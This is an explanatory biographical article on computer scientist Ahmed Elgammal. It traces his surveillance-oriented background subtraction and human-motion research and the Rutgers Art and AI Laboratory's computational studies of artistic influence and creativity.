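# Ahmed Elgammal: computer vision research, the Rutgers Art and AI Laboratory and his companies

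## Education in Alexandria and Maryland, and the doctoral work on detecting people in video

Ahmed Elgammal is an Egyptian-born professor of computer science at Rutgers University in New Jersey, where he founded and directs the Art and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Outside computer science, he is known for analysing the history of painting by computer and for generating new pictures with AI. Rutgers credits him with more than 180 papers, book chapters and books. Most of the early ones are about people in front of cameras, and none are about art.

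Elgammal trained in computer vision, the branch of computer science concerned with getting computers to extract information from images and video. A program receives a digital image as a grid of numbers. Each pixel in a greyscale image has one number for its brightness, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white, and each pixel in a colour image has three. The program has to work out from these numbers where a person ends and a wall begins. This is difficult partly because the numbers also change for irrelevant reasons. For example, when a cloud passes in front of the sun, pixel values change across the image even if nothing in the street has moved.

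### From Arabic print to a Maryland doctorate

Elgammal earned a B.Sc. in 1993 and an M.Sc. in 1996, both in computer science and automatic control, at the University of Alexandria. He then earned a second M.Sc. in 2000 and a Ph.D. in 2002, both in computer science, at the University of Maryland, College Park, according to a Rutgers University biography.

Elgammal's Alexandria thesis, of July 1996, already dealt with images. Rutgers University's *Peer-reviewed publications (Featured)* lists its title as "Bilingual (Arabic/Latin) Document Image analysis with Font independent Arabic Character Recognition". A program that reads scanned pages in two scripts must first identify the script. Printed Arabic letters join up, and many change shape with their position in the word, so the program must also divide each word into letters before identifying them. Elgammal and M. A. Ismail published two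 conference papers on these problems in 2001, when he was well into his surveillance work at Maryland.

In the interview *A Space of Possibilities*, Blanch asked Elgammal whether he had any art education. Elgammal said that he "studied art history" as an undergraduate, but that he also loved mathematics and science and had to choose science. Neither of his Alexandria degrees is in art history, so he may have meant courses alongside his main subject, or something less formal. The interview is condensed, and the biographies list his degrees but not his courses.

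### The surveillance laboratory

At College Park, Elgammal worked in the Computer Vision Laboratory of the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies, where he also held a research faculty post from 2001. Larry Davis, his most senior co-author, had earned his doctorate at Maryland in 1976, returned as a professor in 1981 and chaired the computer science department by 2002. David Harwood, another co-author, specialised in real-time video analysis for surveillance. Ramani Duraiswami, a research scientist whose interests included applied mathematics and fluid dynamics, co-wrote the papers on speeding up the calculations.

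The group wanted cameras that could monitor a site without someone watching the screen. *Real Time Computer Surveillance for Crime Detection* (Davis, 2001), a report to the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, describes a system meant to detect and track people in all weathers, analyse their actions and alert human security officers. One part of the project shared a single swivelling camera among several walkers. Another used the rhythm of changes in a walker's silhouette to judge whether the person was carrying something, so that later software could examine the object and answer the question "is it a gun or a broom?"

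*Background and Foreground Modeling Using Nonparametric Kernel Density Estimation for Visual Surveillance* (Elgammal, Duraiswami and colleagues, 2002) acknowledges further support from Philips Research and from the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for the US intelligence agencies. Elgammal and his colleagues argued for automation partly because existing systems stored huge volumes of video for people to inspect afterwards. A program that picked out the events could direct an operator's attention to them, and the network would not have to carry the rest of the video.

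### Modelling an empty scene

Such a system must first find the moving objects. If the camera stays still, a program can do this by comparing each new frame with a model of the empty scene, a method called background subtraction. The simplest version averages many frames, subtracts the average from the new frame, and marks every pixel where the difference exceeds a fixed limit. This works in a static scene with steady light, because each pixel's value varies around one mean and fits a single Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

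Trees moving in the background make a pixel's values hard to summarize with one average. In *Non-parametric Background Subtraction*, Elgammal, Harwood and Davis describe a pixel that shows sky in one frame, a leaf in the next, then a branch, then some mixture of these. Its values form separate clusters, so their average may be a value the pixel never takes. Chris Stauffer and Eric Grimson had dealt with this by fitting a mixture of three to five bell curves to each pixel, but they still had to choose the number of curves beforehand. The Maryland method keeps the past values themselves and makes no assumption about the overall shape of their distribution.

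It does so by kernel density estimation: place a small bump on each past observation, average the bumps, and read off the height of the result at the new value. With n stored values x₁ to xₙ, the estimated density at a new value x is

Pr(x) = (1/n) × [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − xₙ)]

where K is the bump, here a bell curve of width σ:

K(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

For a colour image, the program multiplies together one such bump per colour channel, each with its own width, and then averages the results. The bump's bell shape only sets how fast the influence of a past value fades with distance. The method does not assume that the data as a whole follow a bell curve.

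In an invented example, a pixel's last six values were 100, 101, 102, 149, 150 and 151, as a dark leaf gave way to brighter sky. Their mean is 125.5 and their standard deviation about 24.5. A single bell curve with that mean and standard deviation has a density of about 0.016 at 125 but only 0.010 at 101. A passer-by in a grey coat who turned the pixel to 125 would therefore count as background, with a higher density than the leaf. The kernel estimate with a width of 2 gives a density at 125 of about 6 × 10⁻³¹, which is effectively zero. At 101, the bump on 101 itself contributes 0.199, the bumps on 100 and 102 contribute 0.176 each, and the three around 150 contribute almost nothing. The total divided by six gives a density of about 0.092.

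The program marks a pixel as foreground when its density falls below a threshold that is the same for the whole image. A higher threshold detects more intruders but also causes more false alarms, so the user adjusts it to keep the false alarm rate acceptable for the site.

Choosing σ, the width of the bumps, takes more care. If the bumps are too narrow, the estimate is uneven and noise falls into the gaps between past values. If they are too wide, the two clumps merge, as they did with the single curve. The width should reflect how much a pixel varies while it shows one object, not the jumps between objects. Elgammal and colleagues take the absolute difference between each stored value and the next, and find the median m of those differences. If a pixel's short-term values follow a bell curve of width σ, the difference between two of them follows a bell curve of width √2σ, and half of those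 differences lie within 0.6745 × √2σ of zero. Setting this distance equal to m gives σ = m / (0.6745 × √2), or about 1.05m.

In the invented example, the differences are 1, 1, 47, 1 and 1. The median is 1, so the single jump from leaf to sky does not affect it. The rule depends on such jumps being rare. If the same six values came in the order 100, 149, 101, 150, 102, 151, the median would be 49 and the width about 51, which is wide enough to hide almost anything.

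The program also updates the sample as the scene changes, dropping the oldest value whenever it adds a new one. To cover a window of W frames with n values, it picks one value at random from each stretch of W/n frames. If it adds values from pixels it has just marked as foreground, a person who stands still for long enough becomes part of the background, but if it leaves them out, a newly parked car can stay marked as foreground indefinitely because its values never enter the model. The 2000 method ran a short-term and a long-term model side by side to ease this conflict.

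Some false detections remain when wind shakes the camera or pushes a branch further than it went in any stored frame. They cluster along the edges in the picture. In a second stage, the program compares each marked pixel with the samples of its neighbours and keeps the highest density it finds. A high value suggests that a piece of background has shifted slightly. Used alone, this check also erases real targets that resemble something next to them, and it removed some correct detections in one published example. The method therefore also requires the whole connected patch to look displaced. The program multiplies the values for all the patch's pixels and treats them as background only if the product is high enough. A shifted branch passes this test, but a person walking past who blends into the background usually fails it because only parts of them match the surroundings.

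Shadows move with the people who cast them and distort their detected outlines. The program can reduce this effect by replacing each pixel's red, green and blue values with the shares of red and green in their total, which a shadow barely changes. But these shares discard brightness, so the program can't distinguish a white shirt from a grey wall. Elgammal and colleagues therefore had the program compare a pixel's new value only with stored values close enough in brightness that a limited shadow or highlight could explain the difference.

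### What the tests measured

The method first appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in Dublin in 2000. Vitalab's *KDE* (2017), a reading note on the conference paper, gives the method's speed as 15 to 20 frames a second for greyscale images of 320 by 240 pixels on a 400 MHz Pentium processor. That leaves some 260 to 350 processor cycles per pixel, too few to compute a hundred exponentials, so the program looks up each bump's height in a precomputed table and stops adding once the sum has passed the threshold. For most pixels that happens early, since most of any frame is background.

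The published evidence on accuracy is thinner. In *Non-Parametric Model for Background Subtraction* (2000), Elgammal, Harwood and Davis claim "very sensitive detection with very low false alarm rates". The longer 2002 article supports the method with example frames of a target half hidden among heavily moving branches in a wood, camouflaged figures walking past an omnidirectional camera, and a rainy day on which the model adapts to the changing weather. These are hard scenes, and the detections look good. But the article gives no error rates and no measured comparison with Stauffer and Grimson's mixtures, so a reader cannot tell how often the method fails. According to the article, a sudden change of light, such as someone switching on a lamp, remains a problem for models built on pixel brightness.

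### Separating people, and the fast Gauss transform

Background subtraction yields patches of moving pixels, and two people who cross in front of a camera form a single patch. Elgammal's doctoral work then separated such people, again using kernel density estimates, this time of clothing colours. The 2002 article describes a standing person as a stack of three regions, head, torso and legs, each with its own colour distribution and usual height on the body. The program learns these colours while a person walks alone. When two people overlap, it assigns each pixel to the person whose model gives its colour and position the higher probability.

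The assignment of pixels depends on where each person stands, and an exhaustive search over positions grows exponentially with the number of people. The program instead starts from the positions in the previous frame and uses them to assign the pixels. It then finds the tops of the heads in the result and takes those as the new positions. To decide who is in front, it draws each person as an ellipse, tries the possible depth orderings, and keeps the one that best matches the pixel labels.

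In the published frames, the method works even for two people in similar trousers, because their different tops are enough to locate them, though it assigns some pixels along the boundary between the trousers to the wrong person. Hands and feet are mostly unlabelled or mislabelled because the three-part body model doesn't include them. The method also requires earlier frames that show people apart, so it can't learn to distinguish two people who are already overlapping when they enter the view.

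Colour models of this kind take a lot of computation to evaluate. If M sample pixels describe a jacket and the program must judge N pixels in the new frame, direct calculation requires evaluating M × N Gaussian functions. Elgammal's dissertation, "Efficient Nonparametric Kernel Density Estimation for Real-time Computer Vision", reduced this work by using the fast Gauss transform, an algorithm that Leslie Greengard and John Strain had published in 1991.

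The transform writes the bell curve between a sample point s and a new point x as a series around a nearby centre c. Each term is the product of a factor that depends only on s and c and a factor that depends only on x and c. The program can therefore sum the s-factors of all the samples near c once and store the totals as a short list of coefficients. It can then evaluate each new point using these coefficients instead of the individual samples. When the samples lie close to the centre, the terms shrink quickly, so a few are enough. The user controls the error by choosing how many terms to keep.

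The fast Gauss transform reduces the computation from M × N steps to about M + N, as Elgammal, Duraiswami and Davis (2003) describe for image segmentation and tracking in *Efficient kernel density estimation using the fast gauss transform*. With 1,000 samples and 10,000 pixels, that means 11,000 steps, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the number of terms, instead of 10 million. The transform saves work only when many new points share one set of samples. In the background model, each pixel has its own set and only one new value per frame to compare with it, so the transform would save little, and lookup tables were used instead.

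The method is also limited by how quickly the number of terms grows with the number of variables. If eight terms suffice for one variable, a direct extension needs 8³ = 512 for the three numbers of a colour and more than a billion for ten variables. *Efficient Evaluation of Gaussian Sums with Applications in Vision and Learning* (Yang, 2005), a later Maryland dissertation under Davis and Duraiswami, started from the problem that the transform had reduced kernel density estimation to linear time in low dimensions but did not extend well to higher ones. This limitation was acceptable for Elgammal's work with colour, which has at most three dimensions.

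Elgammal continued to work on background subtraction after Maryland. He published versions for moving cameras with Ali Elqursh in 2012 and Yizhe Zhu in 2017, dropping the original assumption that the camera is fixed. He also wrote a book on the subject, *Background subtraction* (Elgammal, 2015). Neural networks trained on hand-labelled frames have since outperformed statistical models of single pixels on research benchmarks, but simple background models are still used where the camera is fixed and computing power is scarce.

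## Human motion and object recognition at Rutgers from 2002

Elgammal joined the computer science department at Rutgers in autumn 2002, the year he finished his doctorate, and continued to work on people in video. The following spring he taught a Monday evening seminar on the subject. On the course page, *Looking at People* (2003), Elgammal lists topics from face detection to identifying people by their gait, and asks students to evaluate the assumptions behind each method.

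The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded much of this research. A first grant ran from September 2003 to February 2007. In January 2006 Elgammal began a larger project under a CAREER award, an NSF grant for early-career faculty. His project page, *Generalized Separation of Style and Content on Nonlinear Manifolds*, lists its end date as December 2012, while Rutgers's record lists December 2013. The project plan included a "computer vision virtual classroom" that high school teachers and students would help design.

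The years when Elgammal became an associate and then a full professor are uncertain. The author biography for his 2015 book on background subtraction still lists him as an associate professor, but publishers often reuse old biographies.

### A walking cycle as a circle

Background subtraction gives a program the outline of a person. Elgammal next worked on inferring from that outline how the person's limbs were arranged in three dimensions. His main collaborator was Chan-Su Lee, a graduate student on the CAREER project who later joined Yeungnam University in South Korea.

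Other researchers had built jointed models of the body and searched for the joint angles that best fitted the image. This worked if the program already knew the pose in the previous frame, but finding the first pose was hard. Another approach was to learn a function from image to pose, using labelled examples. But one outline can fit several poses. For example, when a walker's legs pass each other, an outline seen from the side does not show which leg is nearer the camera.

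In *The Role of Manifold Learning in Human Motion Analysis*, Elgammal and Lee therefore learned the function in the opposite direction, from pose to outline. For a given person and camera position, each pose produces only one outline.

They scaled each outline to an image of 60 by 100 pixels. Each pixel holds its distance from the nearest point on the outline, positive inside the body and negative outside, so a small movement of a leg changes the numbers only slightly. Each outline is therefore a list of 6,000 numbers, or a point in a space of 6,000 dimensions. A walker produces very few of the possible lists. Over one stride the point moves along a curve, returning to its start when the cycle repeats. This curve is a manifold, a smooth low-dimensional shape on which complicated data lie. It has one dimension because a single number p, the fraction of the cycle completed, is enough to locate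 a pose on it.

Seen from the side, the two halves of a walking cycle look so similar that the curve twists into something like a figure eight. In their first models, Elgammal and Lee used an algorithm to find each person's curve in the data and then averaged the curves. Later they placed the frames at equal steps around a perfect circle and relied on the learned function to account for the twists. This let them use the same circle for every walker.

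The function uses N reference points spaced around the circle, each with a bump like those in kernel density estimation:

outline(p) = b₁ψ₁(p) + b₂ψ₂(p) + … + bₙψₙ(p)

Here ψ₁(p) is the height at p of the bump on the first reference point, and b₁ is a list of 6,000 coefficients, one per pixel. Each b is in effect an image, and the function blends these images in proportions that change with p. The positions of the training outlines on the circle are known, so the program can find the coefficients by solving a set of linear equations. To place a new outline on the circle, it searches for the value of p that generates the closest match. In one demonstration, ten frames from half a walking cycle were enough to generate convincing outlines for the poses in between.

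### Separating the walker from the walk

Two people at the same point in a stride have different outlines, so each needs a different set of coefficients. Joshua Tenenbaum and William Freeman had shown how to split a collection of still images into two factors, which they called style and content. Elgammal and Lee split the coefficients of their function in a similar way. The content is the pose, which changes from frame to frame, and the style is the person, who stays the same.

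The program writes each training person's coefficients as one long column and sets the columns side by side. It then factors this table by singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, which gives

coefficients for one person = A × s

where everyone shares the large table A and each person has a short list of numbers s. With ten reference points, a person has 60,000 coefficients. If five people were in the training data, s has only five numbers, and the program can describe a newcomer by estimating those five. It can also invent a walker by mixing the lists of two real ones.

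The tests used video of people on treadmills from Carnegie Mellon University. With five people in the training data, the program correctly named the walker in 92% of test frames. Guessing would give 20%, but five is a small number of people to tell apart. A second experiment gives better evidence that s describes the person. Elgammal and Lee took five walking cycles from each of five people, filmed from four angles, and had the program treat all 25 cycles as coming from different walkers. The lists for cycles by the same person were still close together.

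They used the same method for faces, where the content is how far an expression has progressed from neutral to its peak. A model trained on four people recognised smiles, anger and surprise in a fifth person's face.

### The camera angle and the torus

These models treated the camera angle as a handful of separate views. In *Tracking People on a Torus*, Elgammal and Lee made it continuous. A camera that circles a walker at a fixed height returns to its starting angle, so its angle is also a point on a circle. If v is the fraction of the way around, every outline of this walker corresponds to a pair (p, v).

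These pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. On a square sheet with p running upwards and v across, the top and bottom edges show the same poses, so joining them makes a tube. The left and right edges show the same views, so joining the ends of the tube makes the torus. The surface can't be a sphere, because the circle of all poses from one angle and the circle of all angles on one pose have exactly one outline in common, and two circles that cross on a sphere cross twice.

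The program places each pair in ordinary three-dimensional space:

X = (2 + cos 2πp) × cos 2πv

Y = (2 + cos 2πp) × sin 2πv

Z = sin 2πp

This avoids a jump at the end of each stride, when p drops from 1 to 0 although the body has hardly moved. X, Y and Z change smoothly there. One learned function maps points on the torus to outlines, as before. A second maps p alone to the three-dimensional positions of the joints, which do not depend on where the camera is.

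An invented example with two measurements instead of 6,000 shows how an outline can reveal both pose and viewpoint. Suppose a walker's shoulders are 40 cm wide, and the feet are 80 cm apart at full stride and 40 cm apart at half stride. If a distant camera is at an angle θ from the side view, the outline shows the gap between the feet multiplied by cos θ and the shoulder width multiplied by sin θ. The observed outline has a foot gap of 40 cm and a shoulder width of 35 cm. A half stride seen from the side matches the gap but gives a shoulder width of zero. A half stride seen from 60° gives a shoulder width of 34.6 cm but a gap of only 20 cm. A full stride seen from 60° gives a gap of 40 cm and a shoulder width of 34.6 cm, which nearly matches both measurements. The program therefore chooses v = 60/360, or about 0.17, and the value of p for a full stride, then looks up the joint positions for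 that p.

The two measurements do not show whether the left or the right leg is in front. A complete outline contains more clues, but not always enough, so the full system also uses the preceding frames. It keeps 900 guesses on the torus, moves each one forward at a steady speed with some random variation, and generates an outline for each. It then gives more weight to guesses whose outlines match the new frame well.

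### How accurate the torus model was

Elgammal and Lee tested the tracker on HumanEva-I, a Brown University dataset that pairs video with measured positions of people's joints. They trained it on computer-generated outlines of one walking cycle seen from 12 angles. The test videos showed three other people walking around an ellipse, filmed by a single camera. The program was not given the camera's position or settings. The average error per joint was 31.36 mm, or 34.58 mm without the assumption of steady speed.

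An error of about 3 cm is small for a body seen only in outline, but the test was made easier because the program had already received one cycle of each test subject's true joint positions. The error also excludes mistakes about where the person was in the room and which way they faced, because Elgammal and Lee first removed both from the measurements.

They also compared the torus with LLE, Isomap and GPLVM, three algorithms that find a low-dimensional shape from the data alone. The table gives average errors in millimetres.

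| Method | Computer-generated outlines | HumanEva-I video |
|---|---|---|
| Torus, with tracking | 15.5 | 38.2 |
| LLE, with tracking | 77.0 | 66.2 |
| Isomap, with tracking | 77.2 | 61.1 |
| GPLVM in two dimensions, with tracking | 43.3 | 81.8 |
| Most similar stored outline, single frame | 25.4 | 48.5 |
| Torus, single frame | 52.2 | 76.6 |

Knowing the shape in advance clearly helped. But from a single frame, the torus did worse than finding the most similar outline among the 468 training images and copying its pose. Much of the tracker's accuracy therefore came from following the walker over time. The comparison did not include a lookup method that also used earlier frames, so it does not show how much the torus contributed.

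Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The comparison used the first test subject and lists an error of 38.21 mm, but in the main test that subject's error is 24.71 mm and the third subject's is 38.21 mm. In a 2006 workshop paper, *Body Pose Tracking From Uncalibrated Camera Using Supervised Manifold Learning*, Lee and Elgammal report the same errors as in the main test for a tracker with 36 training angles and 600 guesses. Two different set-ups are unlikely to agree to a hundredth of a millimetre for every subject, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. They also note in the workshop paper that the tracker performed worse when the walker faced the camera, a view in which a stride barely changes the outline.

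The program's main limitation is that someone has to specify which motion it is analyzing and what shape that motion has. Walking and running form closed loops, but a golf swing starts and ends in different poses, so Elgammal and Lee used only part of the pose circle for it. The torus can't represent a walker who stops to pick up a bag. They suggested cutting complex movements into simple pieces, and by 2007 they had a model with a richer space of poses, which they applied to a ballet routine. They still had to train that model on the routine beforehand.

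Neural networks trained on many labelled images can now locate people's joints directly from the pixels without being told the action in advance, even in poses and clothes that were not in the training images. Elgammal has recently worked on generating human movement. Rutgers University lists him as a co-author of a 2025 paper on DirectorLLM, a language model used to guide the generation of videos of people.

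### Recognising a bird from its description

In the 2010s Elgammal's group also worked on recognising objects for which ordinary training data were scarce. Many of the more than 10,000 living bird species have few labelled photographs, but encyclopedias describe even obscure species. In *Write a Classifier* (2013), Elhoseiny, Saleh and Elgammal asked whether a program could use such a description to build a recogniser for a species absent from its training images. Mohamed Elhoseiny, the first author, was then in Elgammal's department.

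Zero-shot learning means recognising categories without any training images. Earlier systems usually relied on people to draw up a list of visual attributes, such as "furry" or "striped", and describe each new category in those terms. Elhoseiny and colleagues instead used one ordinary encyclopedia article for each category, with no captions for individual photographs.

Their recogniser, or classifier, is a list of weights c. The program converts a photograph into a list of numbers x, multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A positive total means the photograph shows the category. The program learns the weights for a familiar species from photographs, but it has to predict those for a new species from t, a numerical summary of the article, using two sources of evidence.

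The first is a regression from articles to classifiers, trained on the familiar species. It gives a probability p(c | t) for any proposed set of weights. It is unreliable on its own because it must predict many weights for each classifier and has only one training example per species.

The second is a table W that scores how well an article t and a photograph x go together. Training pushes the score tᵀWx above 2 when they belong to the same species and below −2 when they don't. For a new article, tᵀW is a list of weights that could serve as the classifier. But because W was learned only from familiar species, this classifier isn't guaranteed to reject all of those species.

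The method combines both sources with a further fact: none of the training photographs shows the new species, so a correct classifier should reject every one. The program looks for the weights that minimise

|c|² − α(tᵀWc) − β ln p(c | t) + γ(ζ₁ + ζ₂ + … + ζₙ)

The first term keeps the weights small. The second and third reward agreement with the table and the regression. Each ζ is a penalty for a training photograph that the new classifier wrongly accepts, and α, β and γ set the balance between the terms.

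Elhoseiny and colleagues tested this on 102 categories of flowers and 200 of birds, and reported that the program could predict classifiers for categories it had no images of. The NSF supported further work from 2014 to 2021. A longer version of *Write a Classifier* (2016) extended the method from linear classifiers to ones with curved boundaries. Another group, Ba, Swersky and colleagues, trained a neural network on Wikipedia articles and the same kinds of bird and flower images, and reported significantly better results than earlier methods in *Predicting Deep Zero-Shot Convolutional Neural Networks Using Textual Descriptions* (2015).

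The field later returned to using captions, which Elhoseiny and colleagues had not used. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet and could sort photographs into categories that a user typed in. Current AI models that handle both text and images can compare a photograph with a full written description.

### What makes a photograph look wrong

Another project studied familiar objects that look strange, such as a car with a missing part or a car on top of a house. *Toward a Taxonomy and Computational Models of Abnormalities in Images* (Saleh, Elgammal and colleagues, 2015) showed that the best neural networks of the time often failed to recognise such objects, although people usually can. One network, VGG-19, gave the wrong first answer for 30.5% of ordinary test images and 76.4% of abnormal ones.

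Jacob Feldman, a Rutgers psychologist who studies perception, co-authored the paper and shared an NSF grant with Elgammal for this research from 2013 to 2017. The paper won an Outstanding Student Paper Award at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

The researchers first asked people what was wrong with such pictures. They collected 1,001 abnormal images, partly through web searches for phrases such as "weird living room". Four people explained in their own words what looked odd, which produced a list of 21 reasons. Sixty online workers then marked which reasons applied, with six workers judging each image. When the researchers grouped images with similar answers, they found three kinds of abnormality: an object that was itself odd, an object that did not fit its surroundings, and a scene that was strange as a whole.

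Their program learns only from normal images, as people mostly do. It measures the surprise of an observation as −log P, where P is its probability in normal images. With natural logarithms, a feature found in half of all cars has a surprise of 0.7, and one found in one car in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9. To judge an object, the program first uses basic visual features to decide what it probably is, for example a car. Separate detectors then check 64 attributes, and the program adds up the surprise of their results, giving more weight to reliable detectors and to attributes that matter for cars. It calculates a similar score for the scene, and another for context, based on the object's location, its size and the kind of scene it appears in.

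The three scores have different scales, so the program converts each one into the share of normal images that would score lower. It then uses the highest of the three to rate how abnormal the image is and to give the reason. This was one way to combine different signs of abnormality, a problem that the 2014 study *Abnormal Object Recognition* had left open.

The program scored a random abnormal image higher than a random normal one about 89% of the time. A conventional classifier trained on neural network features reached 85%, even though it had seen abnormal examples in training. But the normal test images came from a standard research collection and many of the abnormal ones came from web searches, so the program may have scored the abnormal images higher partly because of differences between the two sources. The program also covered only six kinds of object, and people had to draw a box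 around each object because automatic detectors generally failed on abnormal ones.

The model was much less successful at explaining what was wrong. In the results Saleh and colleagues list for 990 images, it agreed with the majority of online workers on the kind of abnormality in 494, or 50%. The workers blamed the object itself in 627 cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right 63% of the time. That program would have missed all the strange scenes and objects in the wrong surroundings, though, while the model identified 56% and 51% of them respectively.

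## The Art and AI Laboratory: its founding, its people and its experiments

Elgammal's group was still working on walkers and birds when he began to analyse paintings. In the earliest art paper on Rutgers University's list of his publications, from 2012, he and Ravneet Arora, a master's student, compared ways of sorting paintings into seven artistic styles, from Renaissance to Pop Art. The best method identified the right style for 65% of the paintings (Spratt and Elgammal, *Computational Beauty*, 2014), compared with the 14% expected from guessing.

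The laboratory most likely began around 2014 as the "Digital Humanities Analysis Lab" and was soon renamed. The older name comes from an undated Robohub biography, *Ahmed Elgammal*, which calls him the lab's director; the digital humanities use computers to study art, literature and history. *Dr. Ahmed Elgammal*, a profile on a website about AI artists, reproduces a CV that lists him as director of the Art and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 2014. A paper from August 2014 gives only the computer science department, but one from June 2015 uses the laboratory's newer name.

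Elgammal told Blanch that he did not think a machine could be called intelligent unless it could understand and create cultural products, including music, literature and jokes. He also thought computers could help people study art, because nobody can look at all of art history at once. He said money was hard to find because funders kept the sciences and the arts apart.

Elgammal and Emily Spratt, an art historian at Princeton, surveyed art historians and computer scientists at five American universities in August 2014. Most of the computer scientists expected AI to change the humanities for the better, and most of the art historians did not, but both groups thought they should work together. Spratt later curated the pictures the laboratory generated. Elizabeth Demaray, a sculptor, advises the laboratory on fine art. According to the Art & AI Lab, she and Elgammal also worked with an engineer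 and a biologist on robotic supports that carry houseplants around a home to find sunlight.

### Who influenced whom

Babak Saleh, the doctoral student who was first author of the work on abnormal images, also led the laboratory's first widely reported study of art. In *Toward Automated Discovery of Artistic Influence*, Saleh, Abe and colleagues (2014) asked whether a program could suggest which painters had influenced which. They used 1,710 images of works made between 1412 and 1996 by 66 artists.

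The program describes each picture by what it appears to show, using scores from about 2,600 ready-made detectors, each trained on web images for one everyday word. It treats two pictures with similar scores as similar. To compare two painters, it finds the closest work by one to each work by the other, which gives one distance per painting. The median of these distances usually worked best. Using only the smallest would let a single chance resemblance count as influence.

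The program then rules out any influence on a painter from someone who started work after that painter had stopped. Saleh and colleagues used working periods because some paintings have no exact date. As a result, two contemporaries can each appear to have influenced the other.

For the test, the researchers collected 76 influences that art historians broadly accept. With the median, the five closest candidates for each painter included 29% of these influences, the ten closest 55%, and the 25 closest 84%. Random picks from the other 65 painters would include about 8%, 15% and 38%, or somewhat more after the dates had ruled some painters out. The similarities therefore help identify influences, but a historian would have to discard many suggestions. For the French painter Frédéric Bazille, the program's first five suggestions were Cézanne, Rubens, Dürer, Delacroix and Degas. Only Delacroix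 was among his five known influences; the other four were Manet, Monet, Renoir and Sisley.

The study's best-known example also involves Bazille. The program matched his *Studio 9 Rue de la Condamine* (1870) with *Shuffleton's Barber Shop* (1950) by the American illustrator Norman Rockwell. Both show a group of three men, a stove, chairs and a window in similar positions. Saleh and colleagues searched publications and websites and concluded that no art historian had made the comparison before.

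Griselda Pollock, an art historian at the University of Leeds, thought there was a good reason for that. In *Computers can find similarities between paintings*, published in The Conversation, she asked what anyone would learn from two pot-bellied stoves "except about how people heated rooms pre-central heating". Rockwell was building an American style in opposition to the European modernism that Bazille had helped to begin, which the comparison left out. Even where an influence was real, she wrote, the interesting question was what the later painter did with it. She also argued that tracing influence from one famous artist to the next protects the established canon, which had long left out women and non-European artists.

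McKever (2014), in *Can artificial intelligence really identify artistic influence?*, pointed out that the program detects visual affinity and then uses dates supplied by art historians to determine who could have influenced whom. It has no evidence that the later painter ever saw the earlier work.

Elgammal conceded much of this in The Conversation's *Computer science can only help*, agreeing that influence involves social, personal and historical context, and that his team's approach might rest on a century-old view of art history. He defended the approach as a first step for AI towards what he called a "visual Turing test", in which a machine would judge paintings as well as a person. Spratt and Elgammal went further and described the link between Bazille and Rockwell as "purely formal and coincidental", which makes it an example of similarity but not of influence.

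The objection about the canon is easier to answer. *How much more could art history be about?* (2014), an art history blog post from Bryn Mawr College, called some of Pollock's objections "flimsy" and this one trivial. Only four of the 66 artists were women, but that reflected the choice of data, and the same program could compare any other set of painters.

### Scoring creativity

The next study, *Quantifying Creativity in Art Networks* (Elgammal and Saleh, 2015), used similarity to score the creativity of individual paintings. It defined a creative work as one that is both original and influential, so a painting scores well if it is unlike earlier paintings and like later ones.

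The program compares pairs of paintings and transfers credit between them. If a pair's similarity is above a cutoff, the program transfers credit from the later painting to the earlier one, which the later painter may have imitated. If the similarity is below the cutoff, it transfers credit from the earlier painting to the later one, whose painter did something new. The further the similarity is from the cutoff, the more credit the program transfers.

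In an invented example, paintings A, B and C date from 1500, 1600 and 1700, and the similarity cutoff is 0.5. A and B have a similarity of 0.2, so A passes credit to B with a weight of 0.3. A and C have a similarity of 0.1, so A passes credit to C with a weight of 0.4. B and C have a similarity of 0.9, so C passes credit back to B with a weight of 0.4. B therefore receives three-sevenths of the credit that A passes on and all that C passes on. B scores highest because it differs from the earlier painting and the later one resembles it.

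The program repeats this until the scores settle, much as Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages by the links between them. The full rule for a painting i is

score(i) = (1 − α)/N + α × (credit received from other paintings)

where N is the number of paintings. The first part is the same for everyone. It allows for the chance that two paintings are alike for some reason other than influence, such as belonging to the same movement. Elgammal and Saleh set α to 0.15 for their main charts, so 85% of the total score was shared out equally and the network decided only the rest.

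They ran the program on the 1,710 images from the influence study and on 62,254 paintings from WikiArt, an online collection labelled by artist, date and style. Munch's *The Scream*, Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* and Malevich's abstract paintings of 1915 all scored high for their time, as an art historian might expect. But the program mostly compared subject matter and composition. When it scored religious paintings with extra weight on originality, Leonardo's *Last Supper* scored relatively low because the collection included earlier paintings of the same scene.

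Two of the highest scores turned out to result from dating errors. One collection dated a grid painting by Mondrian to 1910 instead of about 1936, and WikiArt dated Joe Goode's *Tornado* to 1911 instead of 1991. These errors gave Elgammal and Saleh an idea for a test. They changed the dates of ten paintings at a time, ran the program again and compared the scores, repeating this ten times for each style.

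| Style | New date | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclassicism | around 1600 | +5.8% |
| Romanticism | around 1600 | +7.5% |
| Impressionism | around 1600 | +14.7% |
| Cubism | around 1600 | +13.4% |
| Expressionism | around 1600 | +16.8% |
| Renaissance | around 1900 | −8.1% |
| Baroque | around 1900 | −10.2% |

The small gain for Neoclassicism makes sense, since its painters were reviving older art. The test shows that the program applies its definition consistently, but it can't show that the definition is right, because a Cubist painting moved to 1600 is bound to differ from earlier art and resemble the Cubist paintings that follow.

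*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, calls the effect of moving a painting back in time "conceptually wrong", because a work's creativity depends fundamentally on when it was made. The gain in originality is defensible, since a real Cubist painting from 1600 would have been astonishing, but the gain in influence is not, because the program counts three centuries of artists who never saw the painting as its followers. The survey also notes that the newest works have no successors, so the program can score them only on novelty.

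### Style and time

Halperin (2015) reported in *Robots beat art experts at their own game* that Saleh and Elgammal also had a program that named the artist of an unfamiliar painting 60% of the time and its style 45% of the time. Art historians can already name styles, so a program that does only that is of little use to them. The next question was what such a program had to learn about paintings to sort them.

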